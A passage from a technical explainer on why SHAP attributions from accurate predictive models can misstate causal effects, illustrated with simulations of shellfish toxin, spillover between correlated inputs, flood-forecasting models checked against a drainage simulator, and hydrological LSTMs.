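Nobody knows the true effect of light on toxin in Zeeland's shellfish, so researchers cannot check the SHAP value for light against it. In a simulation, they write the rules that produce the outcome and can compare SHAP values with the true effects. A simulation may be much simpler than the sea, but it can show which kinds of error are possible and what causes them.

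### Light and temperature

Suppose the seasons make light and water temperature rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. L and T stand for light and temperature, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Only temperature affects the toxin level:

$$Y = T + \text{noise}$$

The noise also has a variance of 1. Light has no effect on the toxin and doesn't warm the water, so shading the shellfish beds would not change the toxin level.

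The table shows three models an analyst might fit, with their marginal SHAP values on a bright, warm day when L and T are both 2. Each SHAP value is the input's weight times 2.

| Model | How it could arise | R² | SHAP value of light | SHAP value of temperature | True effect of light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = T | Training finds the rule | 0.50 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| f = 0.5T + 0.5L | Training splits the weight between the inputs | 0.475 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
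| f = 0.9L | Nobody measured temperature | 0.405 | 1.8 | not an input | 0 |

The toxin has a variance of 2, half of it noise, so no model can have an R² above 0.50. Splitting the weight equally between temperature (T) and light (L) adds an error of 0.5(T − L). This error has a variance of 0.25 × (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.05, so R² falls to 1 − 1.05/2 = 0.475. The best prediction from light alone is 0.9L, which leaves 0.19 of the temperature variance unexplained and gives an R² of 1 − 1.19/2 = 0.405.

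All three sets of SHAP values describe their models correctly, but only the first gives the right answer about light. Conditional SHAP doesn't solve the problem, because it assigns 0.9 to light even when the model is f = T, by the formula given earlier for two correlated inputs.

Prediction scores are not much help either. With a test set of 144 samples, the same size as the shellfish study's, the second model would appear more accurate than the first about 9 per cent of the time. The third model predicts as well as the available data allow, so one could not tell from its error that light is only a proxy.

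### The same data with a different cause

Now suppose the first variable is rain and the second is nutrients. Each unit of rain washes 0.9 units of nutrients into the water, and other sources supply the rest. Nutrients affect the toxin exactly as temperature did, and rain affects it only through nutrients.

The dataset can have the same numbers as the light example, so the three models and their SHAP values stay the same, but the correct causal answer is different. Raising rain from its average to 2 would add 1.8 units of nutrients and therefore 1.8 units of toxin. The most accurate model, which uses only nutrients, gives rain a SHAP value of 0, while the least accurate, which uses only rain, gives the correct value of 1.8.

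The zero is a fair description of the first model, and rain has no effect if nutrients stay fixed. But someone who used the zero to judge whether a wetter spring would bring more toxin would get the wrong answer.

SHAP values can also have the wrong sign. *Causal SHAP* (2025) includes a simulation of cardiovascular risk in which diet acts through body mass index. The reference effect for the diet score was 0.55, but two standard SHAP methods gave −0.55 and −0.19. A conditional version gave 1.31, which has the right sign but is more than twice the reference value.

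Removing the mediator sometimes solves the problem. In the earlier simulation of subscription renewals, Dillon and colleagues retrained their model with sales calls as its only input, and the SHAP values then agreed better with the true effect of a call. Removing nutrients would work in the same way for rain. In the light example, however, removing temperature would raise light's SHAP value from 0 to 1.8. The two datasets can be identical, so the analyst can't decide from the data alone whether to remove the second variable and has to know whether the first variable affects it.

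### Which model does training produce?

The first model in the table is the most accurate, so we might expect a learning algorithm with enough data to find it. But with little data, a wrong model can be more accurate than the correct one. In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, a review for ecologists, Pichler and Hartig (2022) simulated an outcome with two causes, X and C. X had an effect of 0.5. C had a direct effect of −1.5 and also raised X, and the correlation between X and C was above 0.9. They fitted several linear models to 20 observations, tested them on another 480, and repeated this 10,000 times.

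The model with both inputs recovered the two effects correctly on average but had the largest prediction error, 0.109. A model with only X had an error of 0.107 and estimated the effect of X as −1.0, which has the wrong sign. A model with both inputs and a penalty on large weights had the smallest error, 0.106, but its estimate for X was also negative, at −0.32. These differences in error are tiny, but an analyst who chose the model with the smallest error would get the sign of X's effect wrong. The correct model predicts worse here because 20 observations are too few to estimate two closely related effects precisely.

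Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, tested what happens with more data. They simulated 1,000 observations of five inputs. The first and third each had an effect of 1, and the others had no effect. The first and second had a correlation of 0.9, like temperature and light. They checked whether models would attribute some of the first input's effect to the second, which they call "causal spillover".

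To measure this, they raised one input slightly, recorded how much the prediction changed per unit, and averaged the result over all observations:

$$\text{ACE}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial \hat f(x^{(i)})}{\partial x_k}$$

This is the average conditional effect, where $\hat f$ is the trained model, $x^{(i)}$ is the i-th observation and k is the input. For a linear model, it equals the input's weight. They chose it over Shapley values because it corresponds directly to a regression slope and takes less computation.

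| Algorithm | Spillover to the second input | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | None | It puts no penalty on large weights |
| Neural network without regularization | Almost none | It has no explicit penalty and doesn't hide inputs |
| Boosted regression trees | Slight | Probably the use of trees, since boosting linear models gave no lasting bias |
| Elastic net (regression with a penalty on large weights) | More | Sharing an effect between two inputs reduces the penalty |
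| Random forest | Most | It randomly hides inputs while building each tree |

The penalty in an elastic net depends partly on squared weights. The squares of weights 1 and 0 add up to 1, while those of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 0.5. If two inputs are nearly interchangeable, splitting the weight between them therefore lowers the penalty and barely reduces accuracy. A random forest uses the second input in place of the first when the first is unavailable at a split.

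The neural network's result is encouraging, but people usually train networks with regularization, which discourages a model from fitting noise. One form is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When Pichler and Hartig added dropout at a rate of 0.3, the network's biases became similar to those of the random forest and elastic net. When the two inputs had a correlation of 0.99, the network could not separate them with 1,000 observations, although linear regression could.

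When inputs were strongly correlated, the network needed far more training to separate their effects than to predict reasonably well. Analysts commonly stop training when the error on held-out data stops improving, and by then the network may still give some weight to the wrong input.

Hertel and colleagues trained SHAPformer with random groups of inputs hidden, so its explanations spread credit among correlated inputs by design. They consider this an advantage because the explanations then reflect the relationships in the data and depend less on an arbitrary choice among inputs. However, it also makes it harder to tell which of the correlated inputs is a cause.

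Pichler and Hartig also simulated 100 weakly correlated inputs with only 50, 100 or 600 observations. Every machine-learning method was biased, though the bias shrank as the data grew. Neural networks and the elastic net had the smallest biases and random forests the largest. In real data, analysts can tune models only for prediction, because they don't know the true effects. The settings that minimized prediction error differed from those that minimized the error in estimated effects, but Pichler and Hartig found the difference reassuringly small.

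The shellfish study has hundreds of input values per sample and few positive samples, so it is closer to this case than to the one with 1,000 observations of five inputs. Many of its input values are also strongly correlated, unlike those in the simulation.

These experiments did not measure SHAP values, but in a linear model SHAP values and average conditional effects depend on the same weights, so spillover would distort both. The two can differ in a strongly nonlinear model, where a network with accurate average effects could still have misleading SHAP values for individual cases.

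Changing the SHAP mode doesn't reliably separate correlated inputs either. *The Attribution Impossibility* compared two modes of the SHAP software on simulated data with known effects. When two correlated inputs had equal effects, their ranking was unstable in both modes. As the effects grew further apart, the ranking became stable at the same difference in effect size in both modes.

### When the correlations change

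Pichler and Hartig also simulated a case in which a model trained on an observational study predicts the results of a clinical trial. The outcome is lung cancer, and the possible inputs are smoking, diet and lung volume. Unrecorded financial hardship affects both smoking and diet. Lung volume is a collider, so including it distorts the estimated effect of smoking.

One set of models used smoking, diet and lung volume as inputs, and another used only smoking and diet. The models with lung volume were slightly more accurate on new data from the same kind of observational study. The models without it were more accurate in the simulated trial, which controlled for lung volume and financial hardship so that neither varied with the treatment.

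A test on records with the same correlations as the training data would therefore have favoured the wrong set of inputs. This matters for environmental management because interventions change correlations. For example, opening a sluice in a dry month breaks the usual link between rain and salinity. A model that relied on rain as a proxy for salinity would then predict badly, even if it had been accurate for years.

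These results are the most encouraging for learning about causes from a predictive model. They suggest that a neural network can estimate effects about as well as a regression, without the researcher specifying the shape of each relationship beforehand. However, the researcher must choose the inputs by applying the backdoor criterion to a correct causal graph. Given both light and temperature, an unregularized network with enough data should assign no effect to light. Given light alone, the best it can learn is 0.9L. A network used to estimate the total effect of rain should not receive nutrients as an input.

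Pichler and Hartig argue that researchers can often draw the causal graph from existing scientific knowledge, but that when they can't, estimating it from data is extremely challenging. Hydrologists know that rain affects rivers and not the reverse. A researcher would find it much harder to defend any particular graph for tetrodotoxin, whose source is still unclear.

### The warning in SHAP's documentation

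Scott Lundberg, the first author of the paper that introduced SHAP, also co-wrote the documentation article on causal interpretation. In it, Dillon and colleagues write that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". Their simulation of 10,000 customers supports this by showing several different errors in a single model.

The table adds the results for bugs and discounts to those described earlier. The XGBoost model did not receive data on how much the customer needs the product or how many bugs the customer has encountered, both of which affect renewal.

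| Input | True effect on renewal | Effect suggested by SHAP | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the economy | Positive | Positive and about right | It varies independently of everything else |
| Advertising spend | None | Positive | It reflects monthly usage and recent upgrades |
| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Small and positive | Negative | Customers who need the product less get bigger discounts |
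| Sales calls | Positive | Positive but too small | Later interactions receive much of the credit |

The errors for bugs and discounts come from a hidden confounder, the customer's need for the product. The advertising error arose even though the model included both variables that determine advertising spend. XGBoost is regularized, so it tends to rely on one input that summarizes two causes when this predicts about as well as using them separately. This is another form of spillover, which better measurements of usage and upgrades would not necessarily prevent.

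A company would probably notice something wrong if a model's results seemed to support adding bugs. The advertising result is more dangerous because it is plausible. Dillon and colleagues point out that a company might act on it and discover the mistake only after spending the money. Similarly, an environmental scientist would question a result suggesting that rain reduced streamflow but might accept one suggesting that sunlight increased toxin levels, even if the same kind of confounding caused both errors.

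Dillon and colleagues suggest that when analysts are unsure whether to hold a variable fixed, doing so is generally safer. Leaving out a confounder tends to create effects that don't exist, as with light, while including a mediator tends to hide or divide real ones, as with rain. But the advice is risky for colliders such as lung volume, because including one can also create a false effect.

### Inputs unrelated to the outcome

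An input can receive a SHAP value even if it neither affects the outcome nor varies with it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which a doctor measures blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Glucose follows the rule

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + \text{noise}$$

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, so knowing only what a patient ate says nothing about the diagnosis.

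Carbohydrate intake at breakfast still improves the predictions of a model that also has the glucose reading. A high reading is weaker evidence of diabetes after a large meal, so the best prediction uses G − 0.4C, which removes the meal's contribution to the reading. The Shapley values for carbohydrate are therefore negative when intake is high, which a reader could mistake for evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

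Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor, because it helps a model suppress irrelevant variation in another input. Here, both breakfast and diabetes affect glucose, which makes glucose a collider. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived exact SHAP values for a similar problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Both marginal and conditional SHAP gave the suppressor a nonzero value whenever its noise was correlated with the informative input's noise. Considering only the highest-ranked inputs would not necessarily exclude the suppressor, because its weight could be more than twice the informative input's weight.

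Environmental sensors could easily create the same problem. Suppose an optical instrument for measuring algae also responds to suspended mud. A model that predicts toxin could use a separate mud reading to correct the algae reading. Mud would then receive a negative SHAP value, even though clearing it might have no effect on the toxin. The SHAP value would still be useful to an engineer because it would show that the model depends on the mud sensor working properly.

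One response is to look at each input's relationship with the outcome separately, which would correctly give breakfast no importance. Martin and Haufe note that this can miss inputs that matter only in combination. It would also not solve the light example, because light does predict the toxin on its own.

### Sequence networks and exposure histories

Few simulations test SHAP on networks that take a sequence as input. Hertel and colleagues ran one with 120,000 artificial electricity records, each covering two weeks. SHAPformer and the ordinary transformer predicted almost equally well, with errors of 0.060 and 0.059, but SHAPformer's importance scores were much closer to the reference than the transformer's. The main exception was the month, whose importance SHAPformer underestimated, probably because its effect was about as small as the noise.

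Hertel and colleagues produced the reference for this test by applying SHAP to the process that generated the data, not by listing causal effects. They designed it to account for dependencies between inputs. For example, the hour can be inferred from when the day of the week changes, so the two inputs share information. The previous week's load also reveals the base level and daily pattern that the simulation drew for that record. An input can therefore receive credit as a proxy for something else. SHAPformer's success shows that its explanations reflected the simulated relationships well, but not what would happen if someone changed an input.

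Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, compared SHAP values with known rules more directly. They simulated the lives of 100,000 children from birth to age 16, using patterns from a Danish study. Each child had three fixed characteristics: the mother's age, the parents' ethnicity and whether a parent had diabetes. They also simulated yearly counts of three kinds of adverse event, labelled Loss, SES (for socioeconomic status) and Dynamic.

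They then wrote 12 rules that determined which children developed a disease. Some rules depended on when events happened, and others on whether they were repeated, what order they came in or how close together they were. Under most rules, between 1 and 3 per cent of children developed the disease. To imitate errors in real records, the researchers removed the diagnosis from 10 per cent of affected children in the training data and added it to an equal number of unaffected ones. The test data contained no such errors.

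They trained four deep networks on each rule, including two based on LSTMs, and compared them with logistic regression and XGBoost. No network was best for every rule, but most predictions were extremely accurate. SHAP's success depended much more on the type of rule.

Under one rule, each Loss event added to a total, and a child developed the disease if the total exceeded 1. Events in the first two years counted fully, and later events counted less. SHAP recovered this rule well. The population-wide plots showed that Loss was the only influential variable, that more losses raised the predicted risk, and that early losses mattered most.

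Another rule required the first Dynamic event to happen before the first Loss event. Most models' population plots ranked these two variables highest, but the plots did not show that their order mattered. The models also disagreed, with SHAP values varying widely for XGBoost and hardly at all for a network called InceptionTime. In LSTMAttention, parental diabetes appeared to lower the predicted risk, although it was not part of the rule.

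SHAP values for individual children were more informative. For a child with the disease, the Dynamic and Loss events both had large positive values. For a child without the disease, the Loss event had a positive value, but the negative values for the absence of an earlier Dynamic event outweighed it. A researcher who already suspected that order mattered could find support for this in these plots, but not in a ranking of variables alone.

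The SHAP results were worse after a small change to the rule. The order of events still mattered, but the risk disappeared if the child also had an SES event. All four networks predicted this outcome almost perfectly, scoring between 98.9 and 99.98 per cent on a measure where guessing would score about 2 per cent. But for the children whose SHAP values the researchers examined, many models gave the SES event a value near zero, even though it prevented the disease. None of the models' SHAP values correctly showed the role of Dynamic events. InceptionTime, the most accurate network, gave every Dynamic event a negative value, although an early Dynamic event was necessary for the disease.

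This is strong evidence that accurate predictions don't guarantee a correct causal reading, because the simulation was unusually favourable. The records contained every variable in the rule, there were 100,000 children, and the test data had no errors. Some of the disagreement may arise because SHAP divides credit among separate yearly values when the rule depends on a combination of them. Some may come from how the models behave on the unrealistic histories that SHAP can create when it fills in absent inputs. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

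Coupland and colleagues suggest trying SHAPIQ, software that also scores combinations of inputs. A joint score for a Dynamic event followed by a Loss event could represent an order rule better than two separate scores. They also hope SHAPIQ could help with confounding, but there is less reason to expect that because a combination's score still describes the model's output.

The rules are also an incomplete list of causes. In the simulation, the fixed family characteristics affected how many adverse events a child experienced, so a characteristic that increased the number of losses could cause disease without appearing in any rule. A perfect model would need only the events, and marginal SHAP would give the family characteristic a value of zero, as it did for rain.

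## Comparisons with physical equations and simulators

Researchers made up the rules in those simulations, and a real river may behave differently. For weather and water flow, scientists can run a more realistic test by changing one variable in a set of physical equations, calculating the effect, and comparing it with a trained model's response or its SHAP values.

### A network trained on Lorenz's equations

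In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published three equations for a simplified form of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=10(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The system's state, described by the three numbers x, y and z, circles one of two lobes for a while and then crosses to the other. Small changes have little effect within a lobe, but near the crossing a small change in x or y can determine which lobe comes next.

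*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* trained a small neural network to predict the state a quarter of a time unit ahead, and the network reached an R² of 0.9999 on test data. The paper also used the equations to calculate how a small change in each variable would alter all three variables at the end of that interval. The resulting nine slopes depend only on the physics, not on the network.

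SHAP needs a different physical counterpart, because it measures a contribution relative to a reference and not a slope. The researchers used the average state as the reference. They averaged the physical slopes along a straight line from that state to the current one, then multiplied by the distance between the two:

$$A_{ij}=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\bigl(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

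Here $\bar x$ is the average state and $F_j$ is the later value of variable j according to the equations. This is the Integrated Gradients formula with the physical equations in place of the network, so the result isn't exactly a Shapley value. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide interactions differently, as they did for f = a²b, and Lorenz's equations contain the interactions xz and xy. Running the equations from all eight combinations of current and average values would have given exact Shapley values.

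The researchers compared two families of attribution methods, one of which includes SHAP, with a physical reference built for each family. The scores had the same sign as the matching reference in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, excluding the weakest quarter of the physical effects. The correlation between their sizes was 0.86 to 0.99, except for one method unrelated to SHAP. When the researchers compared each family with the other family's reference, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. A poor match with physics may therefore mean only that the method and the reference measure different things.

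This was an easy test because the network received all three variables and nothing outside the system affected them. It shows that SHAP values can come close to a physical answer when a model is accurate and has complete inputs.

Even here, forecast accuracy was a poor guide to whether an explanation was realistic. The researchers measured how unevenly the system stretches small disturbances at each state. This unevenness is greatest near the crossing between lobes. As it increased, the network's forecasts tended to get worse (a rank correlation of 0.23 with forecast error), but the explanations from six of the seven methods tended to get closer to their physical references (rank correlations of −0.46 to −0.80 with the mismatch). The explanations tended to depart most from the physics inside the lobes, where the forecasts were best.

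The researchers attribute this to errors growing slowly inside a lobe, which lets a network have many wrong slopes there and still forecast well. Near the crossing, wrong slopes quickly lead to wrong forecasts, so training corrects them. The measure of mismatch may also explain part of the result, because it compares the pattern of the nine scores and ignores their overall size. Where the true slopes are small, the same error in one slope distorts that pattern more.

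Similar comparisons exist for full weather models, but they use slopes rather than SHAP values. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a study of the storm Xynthia in which the storm's strength was most sensitive to the same narrow band of moist air in both a neural network and a physical model. In another comparison, the neural network GraphCast exaggerated the influence of moisture tenfold and lacked the upstream influences that physics predicts. The network's slopes were numerically exact, so the discrepancy came from what the network had learned.

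### Three drivers in a simulated drainage network

*Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (November 2026) reports a more detailed test on floods that combine rain and high seas. The researchers trained four kinds of model, none of them an LSTM. The Scenario GNN is a graph neural network, which passes information between connected points on a map of the drainage system. The Hybrid combines a transformer, a graph network and simplified physics. The other two calculate how water moves between neighbouring points, and one of them adds a small neural correction.

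All four models receive the recent water levels and a scenario for the coming hours, which specifies the rain, the storm surge, the tide, and the settings of gates and pumps. To explain a forecast peak, the researchers treat rain (R), surge (S) and tide (T) as three players. The payoff v is the forecast peak minus a high-water threshold. With only three players there are eight combinations, so the researchers can calculate the Shapley values exactly. For rain, the formula is

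$$\phi_R=\tfrac13\bigl[v(R)-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac16\bigl[v(R,S)-v(S)\bigr]+\tfrac16\bigl[v(R,T)-v(T)\bigr]+\tfrac13\bigl[v(R,S,T)-v(S,T)\bigr]$$

An absent driver is set to a fixed reference value, which is zero for future rain and surge and a typical tidal range for the tide. Recent water levels are held fixed and are not a player, so earlier rain that had already filled the drains gets no credit. If past levels had been a player, they might have outweighed all the drivers. When the researchers applied Integrated Gradients to all the inputs of their models for Miami-Dade County, Florida, past water levels were the largest contributor in more than 99 per cent of cases.

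This choice of players also allows a direct comparison with physics. A flood simulator can run each of the eight scenarios, such as a storm with its rain but no surge, and the same formula then gives Shapley values for the simulator. The simulator could not run a scenario that combined Tuesday's temperature from one storm with Wednesday's from another.

For this comparison, the researchers used SWMM, a standard drainage simulator, with an artificial coastal network that had 209 measuring points and one outlet to the sea. They generated 900 storms and used 600 to train the models, 150 to choose the final ones, and 150 to test them. The models received six hours of data and predicted the next six.

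### Paired runs and the response ratio

Shapley values compare a storm's rain with no rain. A flood manager may be more interested in what an extra inch would do, so the researchers also ran the simulator in pairs. The two runs in each pair were identical up to the forecast, and then one had more rain, a higher sea level or a different gate setting. The researchers ran the simulator 51 times for each of the 150 test storms, including runs for the Shapley values and for combinations of rain and sea level.

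The difference between two paired runs is the causal effect of the change within the simulator. There is no confounding, because the researchers made the change themselves and kept everything else the same. They then gave each trained model the same two scenarios and calculated the response ratio

$$k=\operatorname{median}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{model}}}{\Delta_{\text{simulator}}}\right)$$

where Δ is the change in the peak water level at one point in one storm. If extra rain raises the simulator's peak by 10 centimetres and the model's by 7, the ratio is 0.7. A ratio of 1 means that the model's response is the right size, 0 means no response, and a negative ratio means a response in the wrong direction.

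Simulators also make numerical errors. To measure them, the researchers changed the rain by one part in a million and recorded how far the peaks moved. The median movement was 0.02 centimetres, but peaks near a pump could move more than 60 centimetres. The researchers therefore calculated k only from changes larger than both one centimetre and twice the numerical error at that point.

The table gives the main results for 25.4 millimetres (an inch) of added rain and a sea level raised by about 30 centimetres (a foot). Forecast skill is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency when the models receive the storm's actual rain and sea level.

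| | Scenario GNN | Hybrid | Physics with neural correction | Physics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast skill | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Response ratio, added rain | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Response ratio, raised sea | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rain Shapley values, rank correlation with simulator | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Rain Shapley values, average error in cm | −3.0 | −8.0 | −13.6 | −14.5 |

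### Similar skill, different responses to rain

The Scenario GNN and the Hybrid differ by only 0.01 in forecast skill. But when rain was added, the Scenario GNN predicted a lower peak in 19.5 per cent of the cases where the simulated peak rose. The Hybrid made this mistake in 1.9 per cent of cases, and the two physics-based models, whose forecasts were less accurate, in 0.3 per cent or fewer. Choosing the model with the best forecasts would have led to the Hybrid, which is a reasonable choice here, but nobody could have detected the Scenario GNN's problem from forecast skill alone.

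The Shapley values did not reveal the problem either. The Scenario GNN and the Hybrid were equally good at ranking the 207 scored points by the effect of rain. The Scenario GNN's rain values also had the smallest average error: they were 3 centimetres too low, while the simulator's values averaged about 48.5 centimetres in magnitude. A model can apparently be right about the difference between a storm and no storm but wrong about the effect of a slightly wetter storm. The impossibility theorem would lead us to expect this, because a SHAP value depends on predictions far from the case as well as near it. The Scenario GNN's response ratio was indeed lowest for the smallest additions of rain.

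The researchers again used untrained copies of the models, with random weights but the same built-in physics, to test how much of this agreement came from training. The copies' rank correlations for rain were 0.15 to 0.39, compared with 0.77 to 0.94 after training, and their rain values were close to zero. Training therefore produced most of the agreement in ranking and nearly all of the size of the rain values. The researchers used only one untrained copy of each model, so they couldn't measure how much the results depend on the random weights.

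### No response to the sea

In the simulator, a higher sea blocks the outlet, and water backs up through the drains. The higher sea raised average peaks by more than a centimetre at over 20 times as many points in the simulator as in any trained model. The models responded only at the points next to the outlet, so the median response was zero even among the 24 points nearest the sea. The surge Shapley values had an average error of about 2.3 centimetres, almost as large as the 2.36 centimetres for a model that ignores surge completely.

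Unusual inputs cannot fully explain this. Raising the sea by a foot made it rise faster in most test storms than in 99 per cent of the training data, but the median response was also zero when the sea was raised by only 7.6 centimetres. The design of the graph networks explains part of the failure, because each layer passes information about the sea only one link inland. But the physics-based models also failed, even though they can carry a change to nearly every affected point.

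Learning the effect would probably have improved the models' accuracy in training very little. Surge made a measurable contribution in only 9 per cent of the simulated cases, compared with 96 per cent for rain, and its contribution was much smaller. A model can therefore forecast accurately while making almost no use of surge. Analysts who found low SHAP values for surge in such a model could easily conclude that surge doesn't matter, even though it does in the simulator.

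Rain and surge also had a joint effect in the simulator. The researchers measured it as

$$I_{RS}=v(R,S)-v(R,0)-v(0,S)+v(0,0)$$

where R and S are an added amount of rain and of sea level, and 0 means no addition. If the two effects simply added together, this would be zero. It was large enough to detect in roughly a quarter of cases, and every model missed more than 99 per cent of these. Shapley's formula would divide such a joint effect among the drivers, but it can't divide an effect that is missing from the model.

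In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the settings of a gate, a weir and a pump at random so that they could not be confounded with the weather. The four models still had a median response of zero to all three. On a second artificial network, which had valves and no sea, the same kinds of model recovered more than half of the simulated response, while untrained copies recovered almost none. Whether a model learns a cause can therefore depend on the water system as well as the model's design.

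### Five grades of evidence

The researchers call their approach evidence grading. They assign a grade to each kind of explanation, for each model and each water system.

| Grade | Meaning | Explanations with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Agrees with the simulator on every property assessed, and the untrained copy does not | None |
| Supported in part | Agrees on some properties, such as ranking or direction, but not on others, such as size | Rain Shapley values, added rain, and valves on the second network |
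| Shown wrong | Contradicts the simulator, or does no better than a model that never responds | Surge Shapley values, raised sea level, and the gate, weir and pump |
| Not checkable | The water system has no known response to compare with | All driver explanations for real regions |
| Not tested | Nobody made the comparison | Tide Shapley values |

The researchers also set numerical limits for grading a response to a change. They grade it "shown wrong" if k is between −0.2 and 0.2 or if the direction is right less than half the time. Full support requires a k between 0.75 and 1.33, the right direction at least 80 per cent of the time, and a k near zero for an untrained copy of the model. Three of the four models had a k for rain in the range for full support, but the researchers graded all four "supported in part". This seems fair, because every model's response varied less between small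 and large storms than the simulator's did, and every model's rain Shapley values were too small on average.

They also graded answers to the more practical question of how much extra rain would bring a forecast peak up to a high-water threshold. The models scored 0.63 to 0.72 at predicting whether added rain would push the simulated peak past the threshold, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.58 for a simple straight-line rule. They again graded the answers "supported in part". The answers are in millimetres of rain, so a forecaster can compare them with the weather forecast.

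### Why wrong models passed a check on observed data

Nobody can rerun a real flood with different rain, so the researchers tried a check that needs only records. For each past flood, they calculated two forecasts. F uses the actual values of all the drivers. B replaces one driver, such as rain, with the value expected when the forecast was made. F − B is the change the model predicts from the unexpected part of that driver. They compared F − B with Y − B, where Y is the observed peak, by fitting a straight line through many such pairs. A slope near 1 appears to show that the predicted changes were the right size.

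The algebra shows why this can go wrong. Since Y − B equals (F − B) + (Y − F), the slope is

$$\beta=1+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F-B,\;Y-F)}{\operatorname{Var}(F-B)}$$

Y − F is the model's ordinary forecast error, so the slope is 1 whenever that error is uncorrelated with the predicted change, even if the predicted change is wrong.

Suppose rain and surge always arrive together in equal amounts, and each unit of rain raises the peak by 2 centimetres while surge has no effect. A model has mistakenly learned an effect of 1 centimetre per unit for each. The usual peak is 100 centimetres, and the forecast was for no rain.

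| | Storm 1 | Storm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units of rain, and of surge | 10 | 20 |
| Observed peak, Y | 120 | 140 |
| Model's peak with actual rain and surge, F | 120 | 140 |
| Model's peak with no rain but actual surge, B | 110 | 120 |
| Predicted change, F − B | 10 | 20 |
| Observed difference, Y − B | 10 | 20 |
| True effect of rain | 20 | 40 |

The slope is exactly 1, even though the model's response to rain is half the true response. The check misses this error because B comes from the same faulty model. The correct comparison would use the peak that would have occurred without the rain, which no gauge recorded.

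The researchers tested the check on the simulated coastal network, where they knew the right answers. They made deliberately wrong versions of the models by halving or reversing every change in the inputs. The first version of the check required a slope between 0.5 and 2 and had some other conditions. All four half-strength models passed, with slopes of about 1.5 to 1.9. A reversed version of the Hybrid also passed, even though its k for added rain was −0.18. The Scenario GNN passed with a slope of 0.98, even though it predicted a lower peak in a fifth of the cases where added rain raised the peak.

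A stricter version, with a narrower range of slopes, rejected all the deliberately wrong models. But the Scenario GNN still passed, while both physics-based models failed, even though their responses to added rain were closer to the right size. This version required a trained model to predict the right direction at least ten percentage points more often than its untrained copy. The physics-based models could not meet this requirement because their equations make water flow downhill, so their untrained copies already predicted the right direction almost everywhere.

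The check and the paired runs also measure different changes. The check replaces expected rain with the rain that fell, while a paired run adds a fixed amount. The Scenario GNN's Shapley values suggest that a model could be right about one change and wrong about the other.

The researchers also studied six real regions, including Miami-Dade, the Houston bayous and two rivers in northern England. For rain in Miami-Dade in 2019, the two versions of the check gave conflicting results for three of the four models. There was no large storm surge that year, so the records held little information about the sea's effect. Some surge attributions there also came from the models' built-in physics. For these reasons, the researchers graded every driver explanation in the real regions "not checkable".

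They report each of these explanations alongside the grade for the same kind of model on the simulated networks. The grades are useful as a warning about surge but give only weak support for the rain explanations. The researchers did not calibrate the simulated coastal network to Miami-Dade, and the grades for gates and valves differed between the two simulated networks. Their storm generator also drew rain and surge separately, whereas a real hurricane often brings both, which makes it harder to separate their effects in models trained on real storms.

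### Attribution within the simulator

Analysts who have a good simulator can skip the trained model and attribute a flood to its drivers directly. *AutoCF* (Radfar, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds a flood simulation for a past storm and runs it with every combination of coastal water levels, rain and river flow. Three drivers, each present or absent, give eight runs, the same set that Shapley's formula requires. Differences between the runs are causal effects within the simulator, so the analyst doesn't have to establish whether a neural network learned the right response.

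For Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, Radfar and colleagues found that rain was the main reason that buildings and people were exposed to flooding, but that coastal water levels became increasingly important for deep and long-lasting floods. They also cite an earlier study of Hurricane Florence, in which coastal processes accounted for 5.9 per cent of the flooded area but 14 per cent of the exposed buildings. The ranking of drivers therefore depends on which outcome matters to the analyst.

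The Harvey simulation matched observations well, with a median error of about 15 centimetres across eight gauges and a correlation of 0.94 between simulated levels and 55 high-water marks. These comparisons test the simulation only with all its drivers present, because no gauge recorded Harvey without its rain. The flood models' explanations could not be checked because the same kind of observation was missing. Unlike a neural network, however, the simulator uses equations for moving water that came from physics and not from a fit to one storm, which gives independent reasons to trust its response when the rain is removed.

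A simulation's results still depend on the choice of inputs. The software can take coastal water levels from tide gauges. If a gauge in a bay also recorded floodwater draining off the land, the simulation would attribute some of the rain's effect to the coast, and adding more physics to the simulator would not remove this error.

### Testing LSTMs against hydrological principles

Researchers who have no simulator for a particular river may still know how rivers respond in general. For example, warming with no change in rainfall usually increases evaporation and reduces runoff. In *Assessing the physical realism of deep learning hydrologic model projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2022) found that an LSTM trained on 15 river basins could wrongly predict more annual runoff under significant warming. Also training it on the outputs of physical models made the projections more reliable, though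 not always. An LSTM trained on more than 500 basins gave mostly realistic results, probably because the basins covered a wider range of climates.

Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, examined shorter periods by calculating impulse responses, which show how a brief change in one input alters the predicted flow over the following days. They did this for rain, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water the air could take up if enough were available) in 672 North American catchments where an LSTM predicted flow well.

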